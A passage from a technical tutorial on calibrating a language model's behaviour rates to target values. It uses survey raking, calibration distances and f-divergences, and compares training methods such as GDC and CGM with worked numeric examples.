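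Eckstein and Lakhal (2025), in *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures*, give a guarantee that covers far more than tables. Their constraints fix the averages of bounded functions, in N groups that the algorithm handles in turn. They prove that the gap in KL divergence after t cycles is at most a constant times ρ to the power t, with ρ below 1, under three conditions:

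- The dual problem has the same optimal value as the original one, and the two versions of the algorithm match step by step.
- The log of the ratio between each distribution along the way and a fixed reference distribution stays between −R and R, for some finite R. The same holds for the limit.
- The function spaces that define the constraints have a closed sum. For two groups, this means that the angle between the spaces is greater than zero.

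A finite list of features always satisfies the third condition. For KL divergence the theorem gives

ρ = 1 − exp(−4R) / (N·κ²),

where κ measures how close the constraint spaces are to overlapping. With two groups that share no functions, κ² = (1 + c)/(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle. For two yes-or-no features, c is the size of their correlation under the reference distribution, so correlation slows the guaranteed rate as well as the actual one.

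The theorem is of little use for predicting how fast a particular run will converge. For the doubt-and-agreement table with π* as the reference, the guaranteed minimum reduction in the gap is under 2% per cycle, but the actual reduction is about 97%. The theorem is useful to a developer because it guarantees that, when its conditions hold, the gap will keep shrinking by at least a fixed proportion each cycle, even in problems with infinitely many outcomes.

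### Newton's method

Raking adjusts one multiplier at a time and ignores the spillovers until the next step. Newton's method allows for them in advance. It computes the covariance matrix of the features under the current weights, which says how much every rate responds to every multiplier, and changes all the multipliers together:

new λ = old λ + (covariance matrix)⁻¹ × (targets − current rates).

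In the example, the first Newton step moves the multipliers from (0, 0) to (0.761, −0.403), the second moves them to (0.597, −0.406), and the third reaches the solution to three decimal places. Deville and Särndal show that one Newton step from zero gives the multipliers of the linear method, so the result of the first step is the least-squares answer.

In timings reported from 1990, Newton's method typically needed 3 to 5 iterations for a two-way table, while raking could need 15 to 20 and took 3 to 4 times as long to run. On modern hardware, both finish almost instantly for a handful of features, and raking still has the advantage of needing no matrix inversion. Newton's method works better when features are strongly correlated, because it accounts for the correlation directly.

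Newton's method can fail badly when a target is far from the current rate. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of responses and the target is 35%. The correct multiplier is 6.29, which raking reaches in one step. Newton's first step goes to 349, because it is calculated from how weakly the rate responds to the multiplier at 0.1%. Practically every weighted response then shows the behavior, so the variance is close to zero and the next step is meaningless. Shortening any step that fails to raise the dual prevents this.

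### Empty cells and contradictory targets

If no response in the sample voices doubt, no weights can produce a doubt rate of 35%. Raking can also fail when each behavior is common but some combination of them is missing.

Suppose no response both doubts and agrees, and the sample has 200 that only doubt, 550 that only agree and 250 that do neither. Targets of 35% doubt and 65% agreement can be met only if the responses that do neither get zero weight. Raking multiplies weights by positive factors, so it can bring that weight close to zero but never reach it, while the multipliers grow without limit. From one cycle to the next, the reciprocal of the weighted count of these responses rises by 1/227.5. The count is 21 out of 1,000 after 10 cycles, 2.3 after 100 and 0.23 after 1,000. The doubt rate is too low by the same amount, so each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about ten times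 as many cycles.

Qu and colleagues show that this slowdown occurs whenever the limit has zeros that the starting table lacks. *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* (Wang, 2026) proves that the error in the margins then falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. Convergence is never slower than this if the targets are attainable.

Raising the targets to 40% doubt and 70% agreement makes them contradictory, because the two rates can't add up to more than 100% when no response contains both. Raking then settles into a cycle. The rates approach 40% doubt and 60% agreement after each doubt step, and 30% doubt and 70% agreement after each agreement step. *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) describes this behavior in general for two margins, with the distributions after odd steps converging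 to one limit and those after even steps to another. The two limits are the same whichever step comes first.

*Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* (2024) applied raking to real hourly mobility data and found that the algorithm never converged for three hours of the night, when visits were sparse. Each time it matched the row totals, the column totals were off by a fixed amount, and vice versa. The paper fixed this by adding as few entries as possible to the starting table to make the totals attainable.

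For a language model, how to fix an empty cell depends on why it is empty. A combination that appears in none of 1,000 responses may still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, and drawing more responses may fill the cell. Treating the combination as impossible would bias the result, as Si and Zhou warn for surveys. If πr never produces the combination, reweighting cannot create it, and the developer needs new training examples or different targets. Other cells are empty by definition. Every polite refusal is a refusal, for example, so no weights can produce refusals in 5% of responses and polite refusals in 10%.

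Wang notes that for a table with two sets of margins, whether the targets are attainable depends only on which cells are empty, not on the numbers in the others, so a developer can check this before raking. During a run, an error that stops falling suggests that the targets contradict each other. If the error keeps falling but ever more slowly, some cell is probably approaching zero.

### Stopping early

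Deville and Särndal remark that practitioners often stop raking after two iterations. Only the margin adjusted last then matches its target exactly. In the example, stopping after one cycle leaves doubt at 38.4% and agreement at 45%. If the developer had started with agreement, one cycle would have put doubt at 35% and agreement at 40.8%. The order doesn't affect the limit, but it affects which target a short run misses, so it makes sense to adjust the most important margin last.

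Albertus and Berthet show that when raking stops after a fixed number of steps, the resulting bias in survey estimates vanishes as the sample grows, because a large random sample already has nearly the right margins. This does not apply to reward-tuned models. A developer sets a doubt target of 35% because πr is at 20%, and drawing more responses would not narrow that gap. Surveys with heavy nonresponse have a similar problem. In both cases, it makes sense to keep raking until every rate is within a chosen tolerance of its target, which took three cycles here for a tolerance of 0.1 points.

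### What a step does to a policy

A raking step on a policy changes one behavior's multiplier and leaves the others fixed. The agreement rate can still change while its multiplier is fixed. In the first doubt step, the agreement multiplier stayed at zero, but agreement fell from 60% to 53.4%. The agreement rate stayed at 25% among doubtful responses and 69% among the rest.

With many prompts, the prompt mix is another margin to match. One way to match it is to rescale the responses that show the behavior, then rescale each prompt's responses back to their original total, and repeat. For the earlier test set of harmful and harmless requests, the first pass gives the 41.5% already computed. Further passes approach the 45% target, but near it each pass removes less than a fifth of the remaining error. Convergence is slow because the prompt largely determines whether the model refuses. Under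 the weights these passes converge to, the prompt explains 82% of the variance in refusals, and this share takes the place of the squared correlation.

The other way is to make the whole adjustment in one step, using the single λ that gives the right average rate after each prompt's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. No formula gives this λ in general, but the rate always rises with λ, so repeatedly halving an interval that contains it finds it quickly. The same method works for targets on average scores.

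Developers who tune reward bonuses by hand may be raking without knowing it. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, and assuming that training reaches its optimum, tuning doubt alone on this prompt gives a bonus of 0.077 for each doubtful response. Tuning agreement next gives a penalty of 0.034 for each agreeing response and leaves doubt at 38.4%. The bonuses that meet both targets are 0.059 and −0.041, so tuning each one once is not enough, and every further adjustment would require another training run. Drawing responses from πr once, scoring them for both features and raking the stored scores takes much less compute, because each cycle is then only arithmetic. Shi and Estep reweight a fixed set of simulations in much the same way.

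## Choosing the distance

The targets of 35% and 45% in the doubt-and-agreement example don't determine how many responses both express doubt and agree with the user. That number depends on the choice of distance. Raking gives 63.6 per 1,000 responses, while other distances that meet the same targets give values from 54.6 to 73.5.

### One formula for many distances

Deville and Särndal's weight formula is w = d·F(u), where u is the sum of a respondent's features, each times its multiplier. The statistician minimizes the sum of d·G(w/d), where G is a function that is zero when the ratio w/d is 1 and curves upward on both sides. F is the inverse of the derivative of G. For example, if G(r) = (r − 1)²/2, its derivative is r − 1 and F(u) = 1 + u.

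| Distance | F(u) | u = −1.5 | u = 0.9 | u = 1.5 | Doubt and agreement, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (chi-square) | 1 + u | −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 72.4 |
| Deville's function | u + √(1 + u²) | 0.30 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 65.0 |
| Raking | exp(u) | 0.22 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 63.6 |
| Hellinger | 1/(1 − u/2)² | 0.33 | 3.3 | 16 | 58.9 |
| Empirical likelihood | 1/(1 − u) | 0.40 | 10 | undefined | 54.6 |
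| Logit, between 0.5 and 2 | (0.5 + e³ᵘ)/(1 + 0.5e³ᵘ) | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 73.5 |
| Truncated linear, between 0.5 and 2 | 1 + u, cut off at 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 72.4 |

In the example, linear weighting gives a response with neither behavior a weight of 1.090, adds 0.761 if the response expresses doubt and subtracts 0.403 if it agrees. The weights are therefore 1.851 for doubt alone, 0.687 for agreement alone and 1.448 for both. Only raking, which multiplies factors instead of adding terms, keeps the odds ratio between the two behaviors at 0.1515. Linear weighting weakens the link between agreeing and dropping doubts by raising the ratio to 0.188, while empirical likelihood strengthens it, with a ratio of 0.119.

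### Negative weights, huge weights and missing solutions

Linear weights can be computed without iteration, but they can be negative. With targets of 60% doubt and 5% agreement, the weight for plain agreement is −0.06, which gives a weighted count of −33 such responses. A survey analyst may accept a few negative weights if the totals are good, but a policy can't give a response a negative probability. Raking meets the same targets with a weighted count of 40 plain agreements.

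Raking, Hellinger and empirical-likelihood weights are always positive, but they can become dangerously large, especially if a feature is a count or a score with no upper limit. Suppose a feature counts the hedging phrases in a response and its multiplier is 0.3. Before normalization, raking multiplies the probability of a response with 20 hedges by exp(6), or about 403, while linear weighting multiplies it by 7. The empirical-likelihood formula gives no valid weight at even four hedges, so that method would need a much smaller multiplier.

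Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, describe an "ideal" F as one that is defined for every u, stays positive and never rises too steeply. The two most widely used methods fall short because linear weights can be negative and the exponential gets ever steeper. Deville's function in the table, which he proposed in a private meeting, meets all three conditions, since it is always positive and grows only about as fast as 2u.

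Raking, Hellinger and empirical likelihood all have a solution exactly when some set of strictly positive weights meets the targets, because the slope of G becomes infinitely steep as a weight approaches zero. Raking can therefore fail, although Deville and Särndal write that it and the linear method always have a solution. If the targets are 40% doubt and 70% agreement and no response has both, raking cycles forever. The linear method returns an answer, but only by giving the responses that have neither a total weight of minus 100 per 1,000. Hellinger and empirical likelihood are harder to compute because Newton's method can step to a value of u where F doesn't exist. Devaud and Tillé shorten the step when that happens.

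### Bounded weights

The logit and truncated linear methods keep every ratio w/d between a floor L and a ceiling U. Logit ratios approach the bounds smoothly but never reach them, whereas truncated linear ratios can equal a bound. Sautory reports in *Calibration Techniques* that INSEE, the French statistical office, uses these two methods most. In its annual business survey of about 160,000 companies, INSEE keeps the ratios between 0.5 and 2 by default. If the calculation fails to converge, the statisticians widen the bounds, and if that doesn't help, they merge sectors.

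The bounds can't be arbitrarily tight. In the doubt-and-agreement table, 200 doubtful responses have to count as 350, so the ceiling can't be lower than their average weight of 1.75. A ceiling of 1.8 is possible, but it limits the responses that only doubt to 270, down from 286 under raking, and those that also agree have to make up the other 80. Linear and exponential distances give the same result under this ceiling, because the margins leave only one count free to vary and the ceiling fixes it. The combination of doubt and agreement is then more common than under any distance in the table.

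### Why survey statisticians worry less about the choice

Deville and Särndal prove that all these methods have the same variance in large samples. Every F has value 1 and slope 1 at u = 0, so for small u they are close to 1 + u and differ only by terms of order u². In a random sample, the scores shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Their squares shrink faster than the sampling error, so the differences between methods become negligible.

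The doubt-and-agreement table behaves the same way when the targets are close. If they were 21% and 59%, one point from the starting rates, linear weights would put 51.49 responses in the doubt-and-agreement cell and empirical likelihood would put 51.41, a gap of 0.08. With the actual targets, which are 15 points away, the gap is 17.8 responses, more than 200 times as large. For comparison, the standard error of a count of 50 in 1,000 draws is about 7.

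Devaud and Tillé compared distances using data from 284 Swedish municipalities. They drew 10,000 samples, estimated total tax revenue from each, and calibrated to known totals for property values and council seats. With about 60 municipalities per sample, calibration cut the mean squared error by more than 80% under every distance, and the worst distance had an error 9% higher than the best. With samples of 180, the gap was 15%, so the methods had not converged in this small population.

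The theorem is less reassuring for a policy, because drawing more responses from πr doesn't make the scores small. The theorem also concerns totals. Deville and Särndal found that the choice of distance can change individual cell weights considerably while barely changing the variance of the total. That suits an analyst who publishes totals, but someone using a language model gets one response at a time, and the cell weights determine how likely that response is to express doubt, agreement or both.

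The choice of distance also matters when some people don't respond to a survey. Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2024) warn in *Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics* that choosing a distance then amounts to choosing a model of who responds. F(u) has to match one over the probability of responding, and a wrong choice generally biases the estimates.

By analogy, choosing a distance for a policy means assuming something about how reward training changed it, which gives an argument for raking. Suppose the reward combined what the developer wanted with an accidental bonus for agreement. At the optimum of KL-penalized training, the bonus multiplied the probability of every agreeing response by the same exponential factor, apart from normalization on each prompt. Raking applies an exponential tilt, which can cancel that factor exactly. If the target is the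 agreement rate the model would have had without the bonus, raking recovers the policy that training would have produced without it. The other distances generally can't do this across many prompts. The argument's weaknesses are that nobody knows that agreement rate and that real training stops short of the optimum.

### What makes KL(π‖πr) convenient

An f-divergence is the average, over responses drawn from πr, of some convex function f of the ratio π/πr. Survey distances have the same form, with G as f. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that maximizing reward within a limit on an f-divergence gives a policy of the survey form, with the reward in place of the features. Putting the features back gives the calibrated policy for any suitable f:

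π*(y|x) = πr(y|x)·F(λ·φ(x,y) − ν(x)).

The number ν(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. When F is the exponential, ν(x) factors out as division by Z(x), which the developer can estimate by averaging exp(λ·φ) over responses drawn from πr. For the other distances, the developer has to solve an equation for ν(x) on every prompt, and solve it again each time λ changes.

Exponential tilts also have the advantage that if a developer has calibrated doubt and agreement and later adds a target for refusals, calibrating π* to all three targets gives the same policy as starting over from πr. The other distances don't guarantee this. Switching to one of them would also lose the equivalence between correcting the model after KL-penalized reward training and imposing the targets during it.

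### The reverse order and rare responses

Empirical-likelihood weights minimize KL(πr‖π), which means choosing, among the policies that meet the targets, the one that makes responses drawn from πr most probable. KL(πr‖π) and KL(π‖πr) differ greatly for rare behavior. Raising a behavior from 0.1% of responses to 10% gives a KL(π‖πr) of 0.37 nats and a KL(πr‖π) of 0.10. For a cut from 10% to 0.1%, the two values swap. Eliminating a behavior that starts at 10% gives a KL(π‖πr) of only 0.105 nats, but KL(πr‖π) becomes infinite. Minimizing KL(πr‖π) therefore keeps rare responses from disappearing but does little to stop them from becoming common.

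This matters even for a single yes-or-no behavior, if the target covers several prompts. Suppose a model refuses three prompts 2%, 50% and 98% of the time, and the developer raises the average from 50% to 58.8%:

| Distance | Starts at 2% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 3.8% | 72.7% | 99.8% |
| KL(π‖πr) | 5.0% | 72.1% | 99.2% |
| KL(πr‖π) | 8.9% | 68.4% | 98.9% |

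The prompt that the model almost never refuses is probably harmless, yet its refusal rate more than quadruples under KL(πr‖π). This is a reason to avoid the reverse order when raising refusals.

Researchers who study reward training often prefer the opposite order because they worry about mode collapse, in which a model settles on one kind of answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared penalties in training on automatically checked problems. With a KL(π‖π0) penalty, or none, models kept only one style of solution and their Pass@k, the share of problems they solve at least once in k attempts, fell. With KL(π0‖π), they kept several styles. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also found the reversed order clearly better, in a penalty that protects unlikely but plausible tokens. Its reference was a makeshift distribution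 built from the current policy, and the paper's explanation is that with such a reference, penalizing the loss of tokens is safer than forcing close imitation.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite on math problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. KL(π‖π0) worked better, probably because the reverse order, KL(π0‖π), kept the model's answers more random than was useful. The reverse order also doesn't rule out collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under KL(π0‖π), which has the empirical-likelihood form, and proves that the best-rewarded strategy still ends up with nearly all the probability if its lead in reward is large compared with β. Suppose that strategy starts at 10%, its lead is 1 and β is 0.1. By the paper's formula, the other strategies together keep 8.9% of the probability, compared with 0.04% under KL(π‖π0).

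There is therefore some support for the reverse order in reward training, but it is mixed and applies only weakly to calibration. Calibration stops at the target instead of maximizing a reward. Whichever distance the developer picks, the exact π* also keeps, for example, the mix of styles among a prompt's refusals, because all of those refusals get the same weighting factor. Collapse could still happen when a network is trained to imitate π*.

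No choice of distance restores variety that πr has already lost. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six strengths of a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, using a model with half a billion parameters. In one domain, where the initial policy was varied (0.91 on a diversity score), the strongest penalty kept the score at 0.93, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. In a mathematical domain, the same penalty left diversity at 0.10 and cut the share solved to 20.7%, while a method that rehearsed verified solutions reached 81.6%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that a KL penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy, and is worthwhile only if the starting model is reasonably capable.

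### Chi-square and mixtures

Chi-square distance penalizes large increases much more than KL divergence in either direction. With G(r) = (r − 1)²/2, raising a behavior's rate from 0.1% to 10% gives a distance of 4.9, while lowering it from 10% to 0.1% gives 0.05.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this is the right asymmetry when a reward model is unreliable. A reward model trained on π0's responses is accurate for the kinds of response π0 often gives. They prove that the chi-square distance from π0 limits how much the reward model's errors can grow under a new policy, and show that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to those errors.

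Their example has four possible responses. A safe one has probability 1/2 under π0 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare ones have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. The good rare response has a true reward of 1 and the bad one has 0. The fourth response takes the remaining probability and has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse them. If it does, their formulas imply that with n = 10 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty puts 94% of the probability on the bad rare response and 6% on the safe one. A penalty that adds chi-square to KL puts 26% on the bad response and 72% on the safe one. A larger β would improve the KL result here, but they also construct a harder case in which no β does.

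KL is added to chi-square because chi-square alone can push probabilities to zero. For example, with targets of 60% doubt and 5% agreement, chi-square without negative weights removes plain agreement altogether, so the model never agrees without also voicing doubt. The sum of the two distances leaves 21 plain agreements per 1,000, about half as many as raking. The sum also limits how much probabilities can increase. If rewards lie between 0 and R, it keeps π/π0 below roughly 1 + R/β, while KL alone allows exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

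Calibration depends on classifiers instead of a reward model, but classifiers can also fail on responses that were rare in testing. Chi-square, or the mixture, is therefore a sensible choice if the targets would make some rare kind of response much more common. Either one requires the extra step of solving for ν(x) and loses the simple link to reward bonuses.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of f-divergences, the α-divergences, that runs continuously from one order of KL to the other. Survey statisticians have the same family, with Hellinger distance at the midpoint. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared four divergences on GPT-2 and other small models, but as training losses for moving the model towards a target distribution that was already fixed. If the network can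 represent the target exactly, every such loss has the same optimum. In practice, KL from the model to the target gave the most of the desired behavior and the least diversity, and the reverse order gave the opposite. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, did well on both. The ordering held from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

### A cap on π/πr

A developer could also apply the ceiling from survey weighting directly, requiring that no response become more than U times as likely as under πr. If the distance is KL, the solution multiplies πr by exp(λ·φ − ν(x)) or by U, whichever is smaller.

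A cap limits how much more often any behavior can occur, even one that nobody measured. If πr gives dangerous advice in one response in 10,000, a policy with a cap of 2.5 gives it in at most one in 4,000. A small KL divergence doesn't provide comparable protection, because changes in rare behaviors barely affect it. The cap also means that rejection sampling needs at most U draws per response on average.

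The drawback of capping the weights is that some targets become unreachable. Raising refusals from 2% to 5% on one prompt needs a cap of at least 2.5. With several prompts, a lower cap may still allow the right average, but the increase then has to come from prompts the model already refuses fairly often, which may be an advantage for refusals.

With one or two yes-or-no features and moderate targets, a cap changes little. The largest ratio in the raked doubt-and-agreement table is only 1.909. A cap matters more when there are many features, because their factors multiply, or when a feature is an open-ended score such as the count of hedges. A trained network may also exceed the cap on some responses. To look for violations, the developer should draw responses from the new policy and compare their probabilities under that policy and πr, because responses whose probability has grown too much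 appear more often in these draws than in draws from πr.

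## Training a model to hit target rates

Raking assigns weights to stored responses but leaves the network unchanged. To change what the network writes, the developer has to train it, adjusting its parameters in many small steps that each lower a loss. The methods below differ mainly in which loss they use and how they estimate it from a limited number of responses.

### GDC: fit the weights, then train

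Khalifa and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), in 2020. It starts from a pretrained model, which serves as πr.

GDC first draws a large sample of texts from that model and gives each one the weight exp(λ·φ). It then adjusts λ until the weighted share of texts with the feature is close to the target. This is effectively survey calibration with the exponential distance. The weights have the same form as in raking, but GDC finds λ by gradient steps on the squared gap between the weighted rate and the target.

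The second step trains a copy of the network, π, to minimize KL(π\*‖π), which makes responses drawn from π\* as probable as possible under π, as ordinary fine-tuning does with its training texts. GDC has no texts drawn from π\*, so it samples responses from another policy, q, and multiplies each response's gradient by π\*/q. The normalizing constant of π\* only changes the size of the steps, so GDC can leave it out.

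At the start, q is the original model and these multipliers are the survey weights. To raise refusals from 2% to 5% on one prompt, the developer would fine-tune the model on its own responses, counting each refusal 2.5 times and every other response 0.969 times. Once training has brought π closer to π\* than q is, GDC replaces q with π. This replacement helps most when the feature is rare, because the updated model produces it more often than the original did.

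Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write Wikipedia-style biographies. One run had a target rate for female subjects, another had target rates for four professions, and a third had targets of 100% scientists and 50% women.

| Run | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
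| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Female scientists | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

The two rates that had to fall ended close to their targets, but every rate that had to rise stopped well short. Some of the shortfall may have arisen before training, when λ was set. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared gap between the weighted rate and its target fell below 0.01, so with a single target of 50%, they could stop at a weighted rate just above 40%. That could account for up to 10 of the 13.3 missing percentage points in the first run. The tolerance can't explain all of the four-profession result, where the squared gaps add up to about 0.047. Training may also have been too short. In 17 other experiments, all with targets of 100%, the average rate was still rising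 when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

Noisy gradients also slow GDC down. GDC raises the probability of every response it samples, though by different amounts, so a small batch mostly reinforces whichever responses happened to come up. Korbak and colleagues fix this by subtracting a baseline. When the responses are sampled from π, the multiplier becomes proportional to π\*/π − 1, which is positive for responses that are too rare under π and negative for those that are too common. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over samples from π.

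In one test, the target was for every text to contain the word "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in 10,000. With batches of 256 texts, the corrected version of GDC reached a rate of 50% after a million samples, while plain GDC never reached 50%.

### CGM-reward: λ·φ as the reward

Smith and colleagues propose two methods under the name CGM, for "calibrating generative models". The first, CGM-reward, also starts by fitting λ to a sample from the original model, in this case by maximizing the dual. It then minimizes the KL divergence in the other order:

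KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖πr) − (average of λ·φ under π) + a constant.

This is the standard loss for KL-penalized reward training, with πr as the reference policy, λ·φ as the reward and a penalty strength β of 1. A developer can therefore reuse an existing reward-training system. In the refusal example, each refusal receives a reward of 0.947.

At each step, CGM-reward draws a batch from the current policy and calculates log(π/πr) − λ·φ for every response. It then subtracts the other responses' average from each value, for the same reason that Korbak and colleagues subtract their baseline. The update makes responses with below-average values more probable and the rest less probable. Extreme responses have less influence than in GDC because CGM-reward uses the logarithm of the ratio between policies. If π\* makes a response 1,000 times as likely as π does, GDC multiplies that response's gradient by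 1,000, whereas the logarithm of 1,000 is only 6.9.

### CGM-relax: a penalty for missing the target

The second method, CGM-relax, skips the fitting of λ and puts the target into the loss:

(rate − t)² + η·KL(π‖πr).

With several targets, the first term is the sum of the squared errors. The penalty strength η sets how heavily distance from πr counts relative to missing the targets.

Smith and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is again an exponential tilt of πr, provided the network can represent it. Its multiplier satisfies λ = 2(t − rate)/η. The rate therefore always falls somewhat short of the target, and the error shrinks in proportion to η when η is small. Solving this equation for the refusal example, with a start of 2% and a target of 5%, gives:

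| Penalty strength η | Multiplier λ | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 4.95% |
| Exact calibration | 0.947 | 5% |

How small η needs to be depends on the target. With η = 0.1, a model that starts at 20% with a target of 50% reaches 44%, most of the way. The refusal rate in the table moves only a third of the way to its target, because missing by three percentage points adds just 0.0009 to the loss. A developer with a low target therefore needs a much smaller η or a rescaled feature.

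The developer could also use the equation to correct the rate, by overstating the target by ηλ/2. With η = 0.01, a stated target of 5.47% would produce a rate of exactly 5%. This requires knowing λ, which the developer could estimate from a first run.

CGM-relax can also be seen as reward training with a bonus that changes during training. Smith and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of KL-penalized reward training in which the bonus for the behavior is 2/η times the current shortfall from the target rate. With η = 0.01, the bonus for a refusal starts at 6, when the model refuses 2% of the time, and settles at 0.85 as the rate approaches 4.6%. CGM-reward uses a fixed bonus that is right only if training ends at π\*. If the network ends up somewhere else, only CGM-relax adjusts its bonus to the remaining error.

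### Why the naive estimate is biased

The loss contains the model's true rate, which each training step has to estimate from a batch of M responses. Replacing the true rate with φ̄, the average of the feature over the batch, gives (φ̄ − t)², which is larger on average than the true squared error. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the average excess is the variance of φ divided by M.

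If the model refuses exactly 5% of the time, as intended, the naive estimate of the squared gap between its refusal rate and the target averages 0.00074 over batches of 64 responses, instead of zero. That is almost as much as the 0.0009 that a true miss of three percentage points would contribute.

This excess is harmful because it depends on the policy. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is rate × (1 − rate), so moving the rate towards 0% or 100% can lower the loss. The naive squared error, averaged over batches of 64, is lowest at a refusal rate of 4.3%. That rate falls to 2% with batches of 16 and to zero with batches of 10.

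CGM-relax subtracts an estimate of the excess from each batch:

(φ̄ − t)² − Σ(φₘ − φ̄)² / (M(M − 1)).

The result can be negative for a single batch, but its average over many batches is the true squared error.

The gradient must also account for how changing the parameters changes which responses appear. Smith and colleagues multiply each response's contribution by its probability under π divided by the same probability treated as a constant. This ratio equals 1, so it doesn't change the value of the loss, but its derivative captures how the response would become more or less likely. Neither CGM method needs the derivative of φ, so the feature can be a keyword search or a label from another model.

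### The children's stories

Smith and colleagues compared both methods with GDC in their children's-story experiment, which used Gemma-2-9B-IT. The lawyer was a woman in only 18% of the model's stories about a lawyer. The training prompt already asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probability, which reduced the imbalance but left much of it.

They trained on eight professions. The feature was 1 for a female character, −1 for a male character and 0 if the sex was unclear. Its target average was zero for every profession. Each batch contained 64 stories per profession, or 512 in total. They trained each version five times and generated 2,048 stories per profession from each trained model to measure the result.

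GDC removed about 81% of the imbalance. CGM-reward removed slightly more at the same distance from the original model, and the difference was statistically significant. CGM-relax removed up to 94% but moved further from the original. Lowering η improved the balance and increased the distance, as the theory predicts.

Smith and colleagues measured distance by adding the KL divergences in both orders. Even with the smallest η, the sum was below 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token, and they saw no loss of quality in sample stories. The per-token figure makes the change look smaller than it is. The exact tilt that takes a profession from 18% women to 50% gives a sum of only 0.49 nats. Unless most of the eight professions started out far more unbalanced than that, the model must have changed in ways the targets did not require.

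The task was also fairly easy, because the prompt supplied the opening of the story up to the word "named". The model's first word was therefore the character's name, which usually determined the character's sex. Refusals also tend to show in the first few words, but an expression of doubt can come anywhere in a long answer, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well the methods work in that case.

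Smith and colleagues suggest trying CGM-reward first, because it needs no search over η. If the result isn't good enough, they recommend running CGM-relax with a range of η values. CGM-relax also works better with many constraints. Both methods become less accurate when the behavior is very rare.

### When the network cannot reach π\*

If the network can't represent π\*, or training doesn't find it, GDC and CGM-reward tend to produce different approximations. GDC's loss, KL(π\*‖π), pushes π to cover all the responses π\* gives, even if π then also produces responses that are very unlikely under π\*. CGM-reward's loss, KL(π‖π\*), discourages those unlikely responses, but π may drop some that π\* gives, because omissions add little to the loss.

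As an extreme example, suppose a developer trains a small network that can't tell two prompts apart, although π\* refuses one 1% of the time and the other 60%, an average of 30.5%. Minimizing KL(π\*‖π) makes the network refuse both prompts 30.5% of the time. That meets the overall target, but the network now refuses the first prompt, which is probably harmless, far too often. Minimizing KL(π‖π\*) makes it refuse both 11% of the time, so it refuses the first prompt less often but misses the target by almost 20 points. CGM-relax with a small η would end near 30.5%, since its loss measures the rate directly.

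In the comparison by Go and colleagues, by contrast, KL(π‖π\*) produced the desired behavior most often. One would expect this when the target is close to 100%, because π\* then almost never gives a response without the behavior, and the loss puts a large penalty on every such response from π. With a target of 30%, π\* often gives responses without the behavior, so they don't incur this penalty.

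The small penalty for omissions may also have contributed to a collapse that Khalifa and colleagues observed when they compared GDC with KL-penalized reward training. They trained a model to write very positive text. After the reward training, two sentences made up 80% of 10,000 samples, and one of them thanked readers for supporting journalism. Each GDC sample they list appeared only once. However, the model was small, the training pushed strongly towards a rate of 100%, and the reward training used a fixed reward instead of one fitted to a target. On the children's stories, CGM-reward and GDC used the same fitted λ and gave nearly the same result, so the direction of the KL divergence seems to matter less for a large network with a moderate target.

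A model can also meet the target without staying close to π\*. Smith and colleagues calibrated an image model with 463 million parameters, whose pictures of wild animals showed lions 36% of the time and foxes or wolves less than 7%. The target was an equal share for each of six animals. CGM-relax cut the total variation distance from equal shares (the fraction of images that would have to show a different animal) from 0.306 to 0.101. But about 8% of the pictures now showed animals outside the wildlife class, such as cats and dogs, and some others blended several animals. π\* would have changed only how often each animal appeared, not how it was depicted. CGM-reward stayed close to the original model and barely improved the shares.

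### Steering tokens

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of a behavior from the writing of the response. They assign a steering token to each option, such as "male" or "female". The model first draws a token and then writes a response that should match it.

Training combines two losses. The first is the KL divergence from the target shares to the model's probabilities for the steering tokens. The second, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), is meant to make the text depend on the token. It uses individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable. The desirable examples pair a token with a matching text in the target proportions, and the undesirable ones start with a different token and its text.

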